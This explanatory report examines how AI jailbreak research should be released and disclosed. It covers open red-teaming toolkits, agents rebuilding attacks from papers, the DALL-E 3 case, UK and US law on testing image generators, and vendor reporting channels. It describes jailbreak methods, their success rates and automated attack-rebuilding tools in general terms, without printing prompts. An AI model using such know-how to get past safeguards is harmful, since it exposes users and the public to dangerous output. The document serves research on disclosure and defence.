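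The size of these changes is uncertain because the number of raters fell from 17 to 12 between the two rounds, and some first-round rates differ between the study's main text and its appendix. For GPT-4o on text alone, the rate is 4.3% in the main text and 30% in the appendix. The table uses the appendix figures, which are consistent with the changes the group reports between versions.

An outsider could settle such a discrepancy with the full set of prompts and responses, but the group has made only a sample public. Full release, however, would let vendors train their models on the prompts. A better score in a third round might then mean that the model had become safer, or only that it had learned to handle those prompts. A sensible compromise would be to keep a dataset private while it is in use, let outside auditors inspect it, and publish it when a new one replaces it.

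### Skill, access and evidence of misuse

The main objection to open toolkits is that they reduce the skill an attacker needs. OpenRT's team supports this objection by advertising easy setup and a one-line scan as advantages over earlier frameworks. An attacker also needs much less from the toolkit than a tester does, because one method that works on one model is enough, and the published results show which method to pick.

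Defenders need the whole range of attack methods. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests under one method in OpenRT and to 90.5% under another, so a developer who had tried only the first would have thought the model safe. Large vendors can afford to build their own collection of attacks, but a small company that adapts an open-weight model probably cannot, and it may have nobody else to test the result. With a public toolkit, it can run the same attacks as everyone else and train a filter on the output.

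Vendors that host models may also be able to detect a toolkit in use. Against GPT-5.2, the most demanding method in OpenRT made 9,705 calls and used 9.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. A vendor could notice that much traffic from one account. The lightest methods used fewer than 200,000 tokens and would be harder to detect. Nobody monitors a copy of an open-weight model running on a private computer.

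The benefits to small developers justify publishing most of a toolkit like OpenRT, including the software that runs and scores the tests and the older attacks that many models now resist. They do not require the immediate release of the few methods that still work on almost every model. The team could have sent those to the affected vendors first and given other testers gated access. This would have given vendors only a short head start, because the methods were already published, but a few weeks would have been useful to vendors of hosted models.

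There is little evidence that criminals use such toolkits. Trend Micro's *From Defense to Offense* describes a similar problem in ordinary computer security, where attackers take red-teaming tools from GitHub and often run them without changing the code. This makes the misuse of jailbreak toolkits plausible, but none of the researchers discussed here reports a case in which someone used OpenRT, VisInject or the ATLAS entries to cause harm.

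They would have had little chance of finding one, because they wrote their papers around the time of release and a download counter does not record what people do with the files. Vendors of hosted models are in a better position, because they could run OpenRT and search their logs for prompts like the ones it generates.

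## Attack code rebuilt from published papers

Researchers who describe a jailbreak but withhold its code rely on the code being hard to rewrite. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 papers on jailbreaking text models into working code. They then ran each rebuilt attack under conditions as close as possible to the original paper's and compared its success rate with the published one.

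The team published its results in February 2026 and revised them in July. It wanted to keep safety benchmarks up to date, because they lag weeks or months behind the papers when an engineer has to rewrite each new attack by hand. The experiment provides some of the best evidence on withholding, though it wasn't designed to test it.

The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the papers had reported, but this average is small largely because overshoots and shortfalls cancel out. The mean absolute difference was 5.7 points, and individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above it. Only two fell more than 10 points short. The agents took 28.2 minutes per attack on average, and 96 minutes at most.

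The agents rebuilt only eight of the 30 attacks from the text of the paper alone. For the other 22, they could also read the original researchers' official code, so the result is weaker evidence against withholding code than it first appears.

### Rebuilding without the code

Attacks rebuilt from a paper's text alone had success rates averaging about 4.5 points below the published ones, while the 22 attacks with code available averaged about 2 points above. A 4.5-point shortfall would make little difference to an attacker.

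Eight attacks are a small sample, though, and they may differ from the other 22 in ways besides the missing code. Missing code also doesn't always mean that someone chose to withhold it. One of the eight attacks comes from *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025), where Chua, Thai and colleagues now announce a public release of the code in their ethics statement. The agents may have read the paper before the code was available.

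In a more direct test, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks that had public code, each once with the code and once from the paper alone. The original papers reported an average success rate of 77.0%. The versions rebuilt with code reached 86.3%, and those rebuilt from the paper alone reached 66.5%. Removing the code therefore lowered the success rate by almost 20 points, but the paper-only versions still achieved about 86% of the published rate.

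The loss varied greatly between attacks. Two of the simpler ones lost only about 5 points without the code, while one whose original code was more than 2,500 lines long lost 48.6 points. Another, rebuilt from the paper's text alone, scored 54.3%, higher than the published 48.0%. The official code mostly supplied settings and formatting missing from the papers, and few new ideas.

The team chose some of these five attacks because their rebuilt versions had beaten the published rates by the widest margins, so the 20-point loss probably overstates how much code usually contributes. The agents may also have seen some of the public code during training, which would make the text-only versions look better than they should.

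AI agents have also rebuilt social science analyses from published papers. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) gave agents the methods and data of 48 papers without the analysis code. The agents were "quite successful" at rewriting the analyses, and most of their errors came from details the papers did not specify. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two coding agents could reliably reproduce a study's main conclusions from its methods section, but they needed the original code to match its exact figures.

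That difference matters for jailbreaks because attackers and defenders need different degrees of accuracy. An attacker can use a version that works half the time and try again when it fails. A tester who evaluates a product with the same weak version will conclude that the product is safer than it is. Withholding code may therefore hinder people trying to measure a jailbreak more than people trying to misuse it.

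### The cost of a rebuild

Running an agent for half an hour costs little. In a sample of 12 attacks, Fang and colleagues counted an average of 3.86 million tokens per attack. Of these, 3.24 million were cached, and cached tokens cost less because the system reuses text it has already processed. Across the collection, 82.5% of the code was shared between attacks, so someone who has the shared code needs to write relatively little to add a new attack.

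For comparison, *FORGE* (2026), a paper on automated exploitation in software security, describes an earlier system that reproduced 51% of 841 published flaws at $2.77 per flaw. The system failed in 110 cases because it could not set up the vulnerable software, and in 198 because it hit a limit on time or cost. An attacker who targets a hosted chatbot avoids the setup problem, because the vendor already has the model running.

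Fang and colleagues used hosted models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and those companies could make rebuilding attacks harder by refusing such work or watching for it. An attacker could switch to an open-weight model, with some loss of quality. When the team gave the planning work to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, the success rate of one complex attack fell by 54 points, while a simple attack that the agents had rebuilt from text alone did slightly better. The team replaced only one of its three models at a time, so the test does not show how well an attacker could do with open-weight models throughout. All of the models date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones are better at writing code.

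The published success rate also helps, because a person rebuilding an attack can compare their own result with it to see whether something is still wrong. When an attack fell more than 10 points short, the team had an agent look for the cause and try again. In a test on the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, this improved five and cut the average gap from 16.2 points to 7.6. An attacker who already has the method could do the same, so even a success rate, which is among the safest things to publish, is of some use to them.

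### What a paper would have to leave out

Fang and colleagues included only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests. Papers that use common benchmarks may also describe their methods in a more standard way, which would make the attacks easier to rebuild. The averages cover only attacks that the team reproduced, so they don't measure how often attempts to rebuild an attack fail.

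The larger limitation is that many of the papers print their full prompt templates, the reusable wording into which an attacker inserts a request. The team instructed its agents to copy these templates word for word. The template is most of what is new in such an attack, and the missing code does little more than send it to a model and record the answer.

*BreakFun* (2025), another paper on text models, withheld its runnable attack code and uncensored outputs "for safety reasons". The same statement pointed readers to appendices with the prompts, datasets and settings "needed to re-implement every result". Withholding the code may stop someone who cannot program and has no coding agent, but anyone else has little left to work out.

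An attack would probably be harder to rebuild from a paper that withholds its templates, because the agents would have to invent wording that the original researchers may have spent weeks refining. Fang and colleagues warn that small changes to a template can materially alter how a jailbreak behaves. They did not test the effect of withholding templates, however, and a capable model might write an adequate one from a general description. Among the multimodal projects, the PolyJailbreak team left out high-risk prompts and step-by-step instructions, which is therefore likely to offer more protection than withholding code would have, though it also leaves other laboratories with less to check.

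### Multimodal attacks

All 30 attacks target text models. In slides for their July 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Fang and colleagues list multimodal attacks as future work, along with attacks that need access to a model's internal calculations. No comparable test seems to exist for image, audio or video jailbreaks, so the case for or against withholding the code for such jailbreaks rests on indirect evidence.

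How hard a multimodal attack is to rebuild probably depends on what it requires. PAST2HARM relies on published written prompts, so an agent could probably rebuild it about as easily as a text attack. Checking the results, however, would mean generating and judging many images. An attack that needs specially computed images or recordings is more demanding, because the rebuilder may need an open-weight model, a suitable graphics processor and hours of computing, and a small error may ruin the result without an obvious sign of what went wrong. The setup failures and exhausted budgets in the software study suggest that agents struggle more with this kind of work.

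Heavy computation may not hold people back for long, because once one person has produced a working image, others can copy the file. The OpenRT team has also collected image attacks from existing papers into one package. A multimodal team should therefore not assume that the difficulty of the work will keep others from rebuilding its withheld code, though it has better reason to hope so than a team whose attack consists of text.

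### What the Jailbreak Foundry team released

Fang and colleagues released their package, *Jailbreak Foundry*, publicly. It lists all 30 rebuilt attacks, including the eight that had no official code, and includes the system that turns papers into attacks. Its MIT licence allows almost any use. The documentation says that the package is intended for research and authorised testing, and that users are responsible for obeying the law.

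The paper's impact statement acknowledges that the system could help people misuse known jailbreaks by reducing the engineering work needed to run them. It recommends "responsible deployment and release practices" without specifying any, and it does not mention notifying vendors or the researchers whose attacks the agents rebuilt. In the conference slides, Fang and colleagues describe the system as a tool for standardising measurement and write that "we do not publish operational attack recipes", which is hard to reconcile with a package of 30 attacks that anyone can install and run.

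The attacks in the package vary in how useful they would be to a criminal. On GPT-5.1, one of the newer models tested, they succeeded 29.5% of the time on average. Six never worked, and the best succeeded 94% of the time.

For anyone deciding whether to withhold code, the most important part of the package may be a tool that searches for new jailbreak papers, picks out practical attacks on text models and rebuilds them automatically. The example in the documentation searches for papers from the previous 14 days. If someone ran the tool regularly and posted the results, a paper describing an attack on text models could have public attack code within about two weeks, even if its authors had withheld their own.

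### Who has to wait for finished code

Withholding attack code affects only people who cannot rebuild it. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against judging a release only by its effect on the most capable wrongdoers, since many others have less skill. They also expected a paper published without practical tools to often prompt further work that made the attack easier to use.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a criminal network with three roles. "Creators" developed tools to bypass the safeguards of AI services, including Microsoft's own. "Providers" modified the tools and supplied them to customers, often with several tiers of service and payment. "Users" then generated images, many of them sexual pictures of celebrities. The network got into the services with stolen customer credentials, so it was more than a jailbreak operation, and Microsoft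 does not trace its tools to any academic paper. But the case shows that people who only run finished tools can cause much of the harm, and that they may get those tools from a seller long before a public copy appears.

Coding agents also make the two groups harder to tell apart. Someone who can install a package and pay for access to a model may now be able to rebuild an attack without understanding the paper. A teenager who just pastes in whatever works still can't do that, but could use the rebuilt attack if somebody put it on a website.

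### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a team is about to publish a paper on a jailbreak it found for a hosted image generator. Of the 420 people who would misuse the jailbreak, 20 could rebuild the code from the paper and 400 could only run a finished copy. Each person with working code makes five harmful images a week until the vendor installs a filter that stops the attack completely.

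If the team releases the code with the paper, the vendor takes six weeks to build the filter. All 420 people are active for all six weeks and make 420 × 5 × 6 = 12,600 images.

If the team withholds the code, the 20 capable people rebuild it almost at once. After four weeks someone publishes a copy, and the other 400 start using it. The vendor has to work without the code, so its filter takes eight weeks to arrive. At five images per person per week, the 20 make 800 images in the eight weeks (20 × 5 × 8), and the 400 make 8,000 in the remaining four (400 × 5 × 4). The total is 8,800, which is 3,800 fewer than if the team had released the code.

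The next table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time.

| Invented assumptions | Images if the team releases the code | Images if it withholds the code | Effect of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy appears after 4 weeks, filter 2 weeks late | 12,600 | 8,800 | 3,800 fewer |
| Copy appears after 1 week, filter 2 weeks late | 12,600 | 14,800 | 2,200 more |
| Copy appears after 4 weeks, filter 2 weeks late, but 200 people can rebuild | 12,600 | 12,400 | 200 fewer |
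| Copy appears after 4 weeks, filter on time because the vendor got the code privately | 12,600 | 4,600 | 8,000 fewer |

As long as the copy appears before the filter does, withholding reduces misuse when

d / T < R / (R + B)

where d is the extra time the vendor needs, T is the time until a copy appears, R is the number of people who can only run finished code and B is the number who can rebuild it. The number of images per week and the original six weeks drop out. With 400 people in the first group and 20 in the second, the right-hand side is about 0.95, so withholding helps if it delays the vendor by less than 95% of the time it delays the 400.

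The answer is most sensitive to the assumed time until a copy appears. Shortening that time from four weeks to one turned a benefit into a harm, while multiplying the number of capable people by ten did not quite do so. Although the code can be rebuilt in half an hour, a copy may not appear that quickly, because someone also has to decide to share it. The delay therefore depends less on the difficulty of the work than on whether strangers choose to publish, which a research team cannot control.

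Withholding code also delays defenders, which is just as important, and easy rebuilding shortens that delay too. A vendor can give the paper to a coding agent as easily as an attacker can, though the vendor may get a weaker version of the attack and build a filter that misses the original. Smaller developers and academic groups have less time for this. JailbreakBench was created partly because some papers withheld their prompts or code, which made results hard to reproduce and progress hard to track. It requires researchers who submit attacks to include the prompts.

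A team can remove most of the vendor's delay by privately sending the vendor the code. In the example, withholding the code from the public then prevents 8,000 images, or 2,000 if a copy appears after only one week. Private sharing does not help defenders whom the team leaves out, such as a small firm that runs its own model.

The calculation changes again for an open-weight model on a private computer, because no filter is ever added. A slower defence therefore does no extra harm, and withholding the code for four weeks still prevents the same 8,000 images, but misuse continues indefinitely once a copy is out.

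Counting images also treats every misuse as equally bad. If the 20 capable people wanted help with a weapon and the other 400 wanted offensive pictures, the 20 could cause nearly all the harm, and withholding the code would do almost nothing to stop them. For a jailbreak that dangerous, the team would have to consider withholding the method too.

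## The DALL-E 3 report of 2023 and the law on testing image generators

Privately giving a vendor a working attack helps only if the vendor acts on it. In December 2023 Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, found what he believed was a way past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. Microsoft sold the same model as part of Microsoft Designer and Copilot Designer. Over the next three months Jones took his concerns to his managers, OpenAI, the public, members of Congress, a federal regulator and Microsoft's board.

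### From an internal report to the Federal Trade Commission

Jones told his managers about the flaw on 1 December, and they had him report it in Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The security team replied the same day, in a message Jones later gave to GeekWire. The team wrote that it monitored threats to Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts, that his report did not seem to affect either, and that he should try OpenAI's website. It then closed the case. Jones submitted the details through that website on 9 December and received no reply.

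On 14 December, Jones published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. He wrote that OpenAI had not fixed a flaw that let users bypass some of the content filters and make disturbing, violent images, but he did not describe the technique. Because Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board, he also told his managers about the letter. His manager soon replied that the legal department wanted it deleted immediately and would email its reasons. Jones deleted the letter but, according to *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), never received the reasons.

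He had disclosed the flaw's existence and severity but withheld the method, roughly as a cautious researcher would. He was less cautious about timing. He published his letter five days after reporting the flaw to OpenAI through a web form, while CERT/CC allows 45 days, although the letter gave attackers little they could use.

In late January 2024, explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group that commonly used Microsoft Designer, among other tools. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that Designer was the source but strengthened the product's safeguards, according to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*. On 30 January Jones wrote to two senators, a congressman and the attorney general of Washington State, and attached the deleted letter. The legal department had kept the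 letter out of public view for less than seven weeks when GeekWire obtained and published the correspondence.

Jones met Senate staff in February. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and to a committee of Microsoft's board. Fortune (2024) reported that the FTC confirmed receiving his letter and declined to comment further.

In his March letters, Jones wrote mostly about a different problem, which was that Copilot Designer sometimes produced harmful images in response to innocent requests. A request for a car accident, for example, might produce an image of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of the car. OpenAI had disclosed a tendency of this kind in October 2023. Jones had asked Microsoft to withdraw the product, and then at least to add warnings and change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+".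 By his account, Microsoft had done neither. He gave the board committee a link to more than 200 images.

### The dispute over the technique

Microsoft and OpenAI both said that the December technique did not work. Microsoft said its investigation found that the technique did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image products. It also said it had recommended its internal channels to Jones so that it could test his concerns before he went public. Jones responded with the message that had closed his case. Microsoft said a senior product leader had passed his feedback to OpenAI, which said it had investigated as soon as it received the report.

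These accounts may be partly compatible. Jones claimed to have bypassed some of the safeguards, and OpenAI described several layers, which included refusing forbidden requests and checking every finished image. If an input gets past one layer but a later one catches the result, the finder may report a bypass even though the vendor thinks its safeguards worked. But Jones also wrote that the flaw let him create disturbing images, so some images must have got through. He may have applied a stricter standard than the vendors.

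An outsider cannot settle the matter, because Jones's letters do not describe the technique and the companies' public statements do not describe their tests. A dated record of the product, the inputs and the number of attempts would have let a third party repeat the test. Jones asked the government to set up a system for reporting and tracking such problems.

### One model sold by two companies

Microsoft's security team judged the report by whether the problem threatened Microsoft's network. That test suits a stolen password, but it misses most of what can go wrong with an image generator. The team then referred Jones to OpenAI, even though both companies could have had something to fix.

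In Koch and colleagues' terms, OpenAI was the supplier and Microsoft the developer of a product built on OpenAI's model. OpenAI could retrain the model, which would eventually help every customer. Microsoft could add a filter to Designer without waiting for OpenAI, and was better placed to know whether its existing filters already stopped the technique. A finder should therefore send the same report to both and tell each that the other has it. It also makes sense to test each product separately, since a jailbreak that fails in ChatGPT may work in Designer.

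Other companies could buy access to DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's API. Someone who finds a flaw cannot identify those customers, but OpenAI can, so it is up to OpenAI to warn them. If it rejects the report, as it did here, the warning does not reach them.

Reports could get lost inside a single company too. Jones wrote that Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI received concerns through an email address that reached five employees, and that it issued no tracking numbers. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product's team. This was the situation in early 2024, and OpenAI has since opened a bug bounty for jailbreaks.

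### Evidence that a tester may not create

Jones could collect 200 images and send them to a board committee because the images, though unpleasant, were apparently lawful to possess. If the flaw had produced sexual images of children, making the collection and sending it could each have been a serious crime.

British law already prohibits making, possessing or distributing such images, including those made with AI. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, wrote in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can produce them. The same obstacles apply to testing for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without the subject's consent. Developers therefore cannot tell when their safeguards fail, or check that a fix works.

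Industry guidance runs into the same difficulty. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* advises testers to reflect how offenders behave while staying within the law, but that behavior includes making illegal images.

Some testers look for lawful substitutes. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, suggests that a model able to depict both children and naked adults can combine the two, so a tester could check for each ability separately. Removing either ability is difficult. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, describes an experiment in which her team automatically filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, and the model could still draw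 a child wearing glasses.

Such tests measure what a model can draw, but not whether a product's filters would stop a particular jailbreak, because a vendor may screen for child abuse far more strictly than for adult nudity. Having software judge the outputs would spare testers the distress of looking at them, but the model would still create the images.

Adults are easier to protect than children in a test, because a tester who wants to know whether a generator will make nude images of a real person can use photographs of an adult who has agreed to it, while a child cannot give that consent.

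### Britain's authorised testers

To get around this problem, the British government announced a law on 12 November 2025 that would let ministers designate AI developers and charities as authorised testers (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). One likely candidate was the Internet Watch Foundation, which had recorded 426 reports of AI-generated child abuse material that year, up from 199 in 2024.

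The bill then before Parliament already contained a narrower power to authorise tests for child abuse images. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) sets out amendments extending this power to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images throughout the United Kingdom. Parliament passed the measure as part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and the testing provisions came into force on 29 June 2026.

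Those provisions do not yet protect people in Britain who make illegal images to test a safeguard. They allow the Secretary of State to create the defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve, and then to authorise particular testers. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have made the regulations.

Ministers will be able to attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it. They will also be able to make breaking the conditions a criminal offence, punishable by a fine. The defence can cover activities carried out "in connection with" testing, and the listed offences include sharing illegal images as well as making them. The regulations could therefore let one authorised tester send evidence to another, depending on how ministers write them.

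In a statement on its website, the Internet Watch Foundation said the plan "could be a vital step" towards making products safe before release. The plan suits large developers and established charities, which can apply in advance and pay the fees. It offers much less to somebody like Jones, who found a flaw and then looked for the right place to report it. A user who gets an illegal image from an innocent request will also lack authorisation.

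### The position in the United States

Mithani found no federal protection for companies or researchers who test whether a model can create child abuse images. Arkansas has an exception for such testing, but it does not shield anyone from federal prosecution. Only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which also receives reports from technology companies, has federal authorisation to handle the material. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has urged Congress to protect responsible testers, according to Newser.

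A recent court decision could easily give testers false comfort. Federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, with using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children, and with possessing them, distributing them and sending them to a minor. On 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States v. Anderegg*, reasoned that the Supreme Court had protected the private possession of obscene material at home in 1969, and in 2002 had rejected the government's main arguments for banning images that depict no real child. Lee had concerns about where those precedents led but wrote that "we are not free to redraw them ourselves".

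The decision gives a research team little protection. It concerns possession at home, not on a university server or a company laptop in an office. The charges of producing and distributing the images still stand, and a tester does both by generating an image and sending it to a vendor as proof. The government had also conceded that Anderegg's images showed no actual child. A tester might struggle to prove the same of a test image, because some generators were trained on photographs of real abuse.

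The law may change again. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain*, notes that British law has no equivalent to the constitutional right that Anderegg relied on. A team with members in both countries has to satisfy the stricter rules.

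### What researchers can still share

Gated access does not work for images of child abuse, because a data use agreement cannot make it lawful to send or receive an illegal file. The PAST2HARM team's plan to give vetted researchers the images it withheld could not cover such images, however careful the vetting. A British authorisation also could not protect an American vendor that received the evidence, because a British minister cannot grant a defence under American law.

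Text carries some legal risk too. According to the British government's factsheet, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends an existing offence of possessing guidance on the sexual abuse of children to cover guidance on making AI-generated images of such abuse. A list of prompts designed to produce these images might count as guidance, so a British team would need legal advice before storing or publishing one. The Act also makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply a model optimised to make the images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government says this offence is aimed at offenders and will not criminalise AI developers, but a researcher who modified an open-weight model for this purpose would want authorisation first.

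For a hosted model, a tester can often prove a bypass with output that breaks the vendor's rules but not the law, such as a gory picture. The tester can report the inputs, times and model version, and the vendor can then investigate whether the same method defeats its stricter filters. Such output is weaker evidence than an illegal image would be, and a vendor can dismiss the report by saying that its child-safety filter would have blocked illegal images.

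A tester who continues until the illegal image appears takes a legal risk, even if they plan to delete it. The Anderegg case began when Meta told the National Center about images sent through Instagram, and investigators traced the account to him. A vendor that finds such an image in its logs may likewise report the account before anyone reads the researcher's explanation.

Thorn's engineers build the software, and partners with permission to hold abuse images check how well it performs. A jailbreak team could test its method more safely in a similar way, by giving it to an authorised body that would run the test, keep the images and send back only the success rate. This takes longer, as Thorn's engineers have found, because every failed attempt means waiting for a partner's reply.

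## How AI vendors receive jailbreak reports

In 2023, Shane Jones reported his DALL-E 3 findings to OpenAI through a form on its website and got no reply. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study of 264 AI vendors, found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and very few of those accepted jailbreak reports.

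### What 264 vendors accept

The team drew its sample from product lists from the market research firm Gartner, covering nine AI categories. The sample includes developers of large models, such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and companies that sell AI applications or the tools for building them. It excludes companies that have only added a chatbot to their website.

For each vendor, the team searched its website, bug bounty platforms, search engines and security.txt files, which list where to report a flaw. The team found documents for 168 vendors, though some consisted of an email address and a few lines of text. Of all 264 vendors, 40% paid for reports and 16% had a formal policy for accepting them without payment.

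Only 48 vendors explicitly mentioned AI flaws. The team divided the relevant passages into 422 units and sorted them by theme. To check the method, two researchers independently coded 100 units, with high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The team then counted how often vendors listed each type of flaw as eligible or ineligible for reporting.

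| Type of flaw | Eligible | Ineligible | Share eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access (reading another customer's data, for example) | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a private model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial example (an altered input that makes a model err) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection (planted text that hijacks a model) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
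| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are shares of a small number of mentions. The 27% for jailbreaks is three mentions out of 11, and two more acceptances among those 11 would have made it 45%. The three vendors that accepted jailbreaks are about 6% of the 48 that mention AI and about 1% of the whole sample. Most of the 48 do not mention jailbreaks. The paper gives slightly different percentages for harmful output and hallucination in different places, and the table uses the ones that match its counts.

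Vendors are most willing to accept reports of flaws that would count as security failures in any software, such as one customer reading another's data, and least willing to accept complaints about what a model produces. Piao and colleagues found that 5% of all vendors accept reports about content problems such as toxicity and misinformation, although these account for 41% of the incidents they studied in a public database. The database relies heavily on news reports, which favour publicly visible incidents, so the true share of content problems may be smaller.

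### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 vendors "proactive" because these vendors clarify how to report AI flaws, though a vendor can do this without accepting jailbreaks. Nine of the 46 actively encourage AI reports and publish detailed guidance, including Google, which excludes jailbreaks. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI products or flaws to the lists in their ordinary policies. The last eight, including OpenAI, send people with AI problems to a separate form or email address and offer no reward for reports made there.

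The 115 "silent" vendors have a policy or a contact address but have not updated it for AI. Some may still act on a report. For example, the maker of Cursor, a coding tool, has fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy does not mention AI. Of the silent vendors, 49 use platforms such as HackerOne, where the submission form has a category for AI flaws, so a researcher can file a report but may not know whether the vendor will consider it.

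The remaining 103 are "restrictive", a label that covers two quite different situations. Seven of these vendors explicitly refuse AI reports, while 96 have no reporting channel at all, in many cases perhaps because they are young companies that have not written a policy. (The counts do not fully add up, since 46 proactive vendors and seven that refuse make 53, more than the 48 that mention AI. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall picture.)

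About 67% of the policies that mention AI include a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. But jailbreak researchers may not benefit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers breaks vendors' usage rules, and that a safe harbour may not clearly apply to a type of flaw that the programme excludes.

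Piao and colleagues tracked changes in these policies only until August 2025, and several large vendors have revised theirs since.

### One jailbreak reported to three vendors

Few publications describe what happens to a jailbreak report after someone sends it, and vendor policies do not show this. One exception is *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026), published in September 2026 by a researcher at McGill University. It describes a jailbreak that got text models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to answer harmful requests, and records Rivasseau's attempts to notify all three companies.

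Rivasseau wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, but got no meaningful response. Finding no other channel for reporting jailbreaks, Rivasseau emailed safety researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers. One answered, received a detailed report and promised to circulate it to the relevant teams.

OpenAI replied within days to a report that Rivasseau filed through its content form on 20 May. After Rivasseau sent a full transcript and an explanation, OpenAI's support staff sent thanks and passed the findings to the teams responsible. Rivasseau also submitted two reports with details and screenshots through Gemini's feedback tool on the same day, but Google did not reply to either.

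The vendors' replies did not match the later changes to their models. By 5 June, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was giving shorter and less detailed answers to the harmful requests. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which enforced a setting that Rivasseau had recommended as the easiest way to stop the attack. Rivasseau would like to think the report contributed to Anthropic's decision but cannot confirm it, and notes that other developers were already moving in the same direction. OpenAI replied fastest but is the only one of the three for which Rivasseau records no later change. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a friendly reply means the vendor has fixed the problem or that silence means nobody read the report.

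Rivasseau writes that "we are not releasing our findings for now", to give the companies time to respond, but the same paper describes the method in full. The latest event it mentions took place on 9 June, so the statement is probably left over from a draft that Rivasseau submitted for review. If so, the embargo lasted at least 104 days from the reports of 20 May, more than twice CERT/CC's 45 days. That is a reasonable wait, but Rivasseau gives no end date and describes no agreement with the vendors about when to publish.

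Rivasseau still withholds the code and plans to publish it only when fixes have made it useless. But the method is now public, and coding agents can rebuild many text attacks from a paper, so withholding the code probably offers little protection.

The log covers one researcher reporting one jailbreak, which is too little to establish how any of the three companies usually behaves. Still, the outcome can depend heavily on the channel. Writing to Anthropic's official address produced nothing useful, while an email to one of its employees at least got the report into the company. Someone without a university address or any knowledge of the research literature might not have thought to email an employee.

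### What the largest vendors offer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe similar problems in their August 2026 essay. Gleave's organisation tests models for vendors and governments, and Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks and struggled to report them. The paid channels and outside experts they call for could bring work to people like them. Their account of the rules is more convincing where the vendors' own statements support it, and statements from OpenAI and Google support several important points.

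Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) reportedly exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Google announced its exclusion when it launched a new reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues among the exclusions. Google asks people to report these problems through the feedback features in its products instead.

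Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those features. One is a thumbs-down button that lets the user label an answer "Offensive/Unsafe" or choose "Took a harmful action". The user gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. Another is a form for reporting unlawful content, where Google warns that it may not take any action. Both are designed for complaints about a particular answer, and neither has a place to explain a method that works on hundreds of requests.

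SpaceXAI tells researchers to email problems with its models to a safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address and included the redacted screenshots of chemical weapon guidance. He received only an automatic reply. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, as Google may have done with Rivasseau's, but a researcher who hears nothing has no basis for deciding when it is safe to publish.

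OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also has an unpaid programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Researchers have to report jailbreaks for most other kinds of harm through a general form or a safety address, as Rivasseau did.

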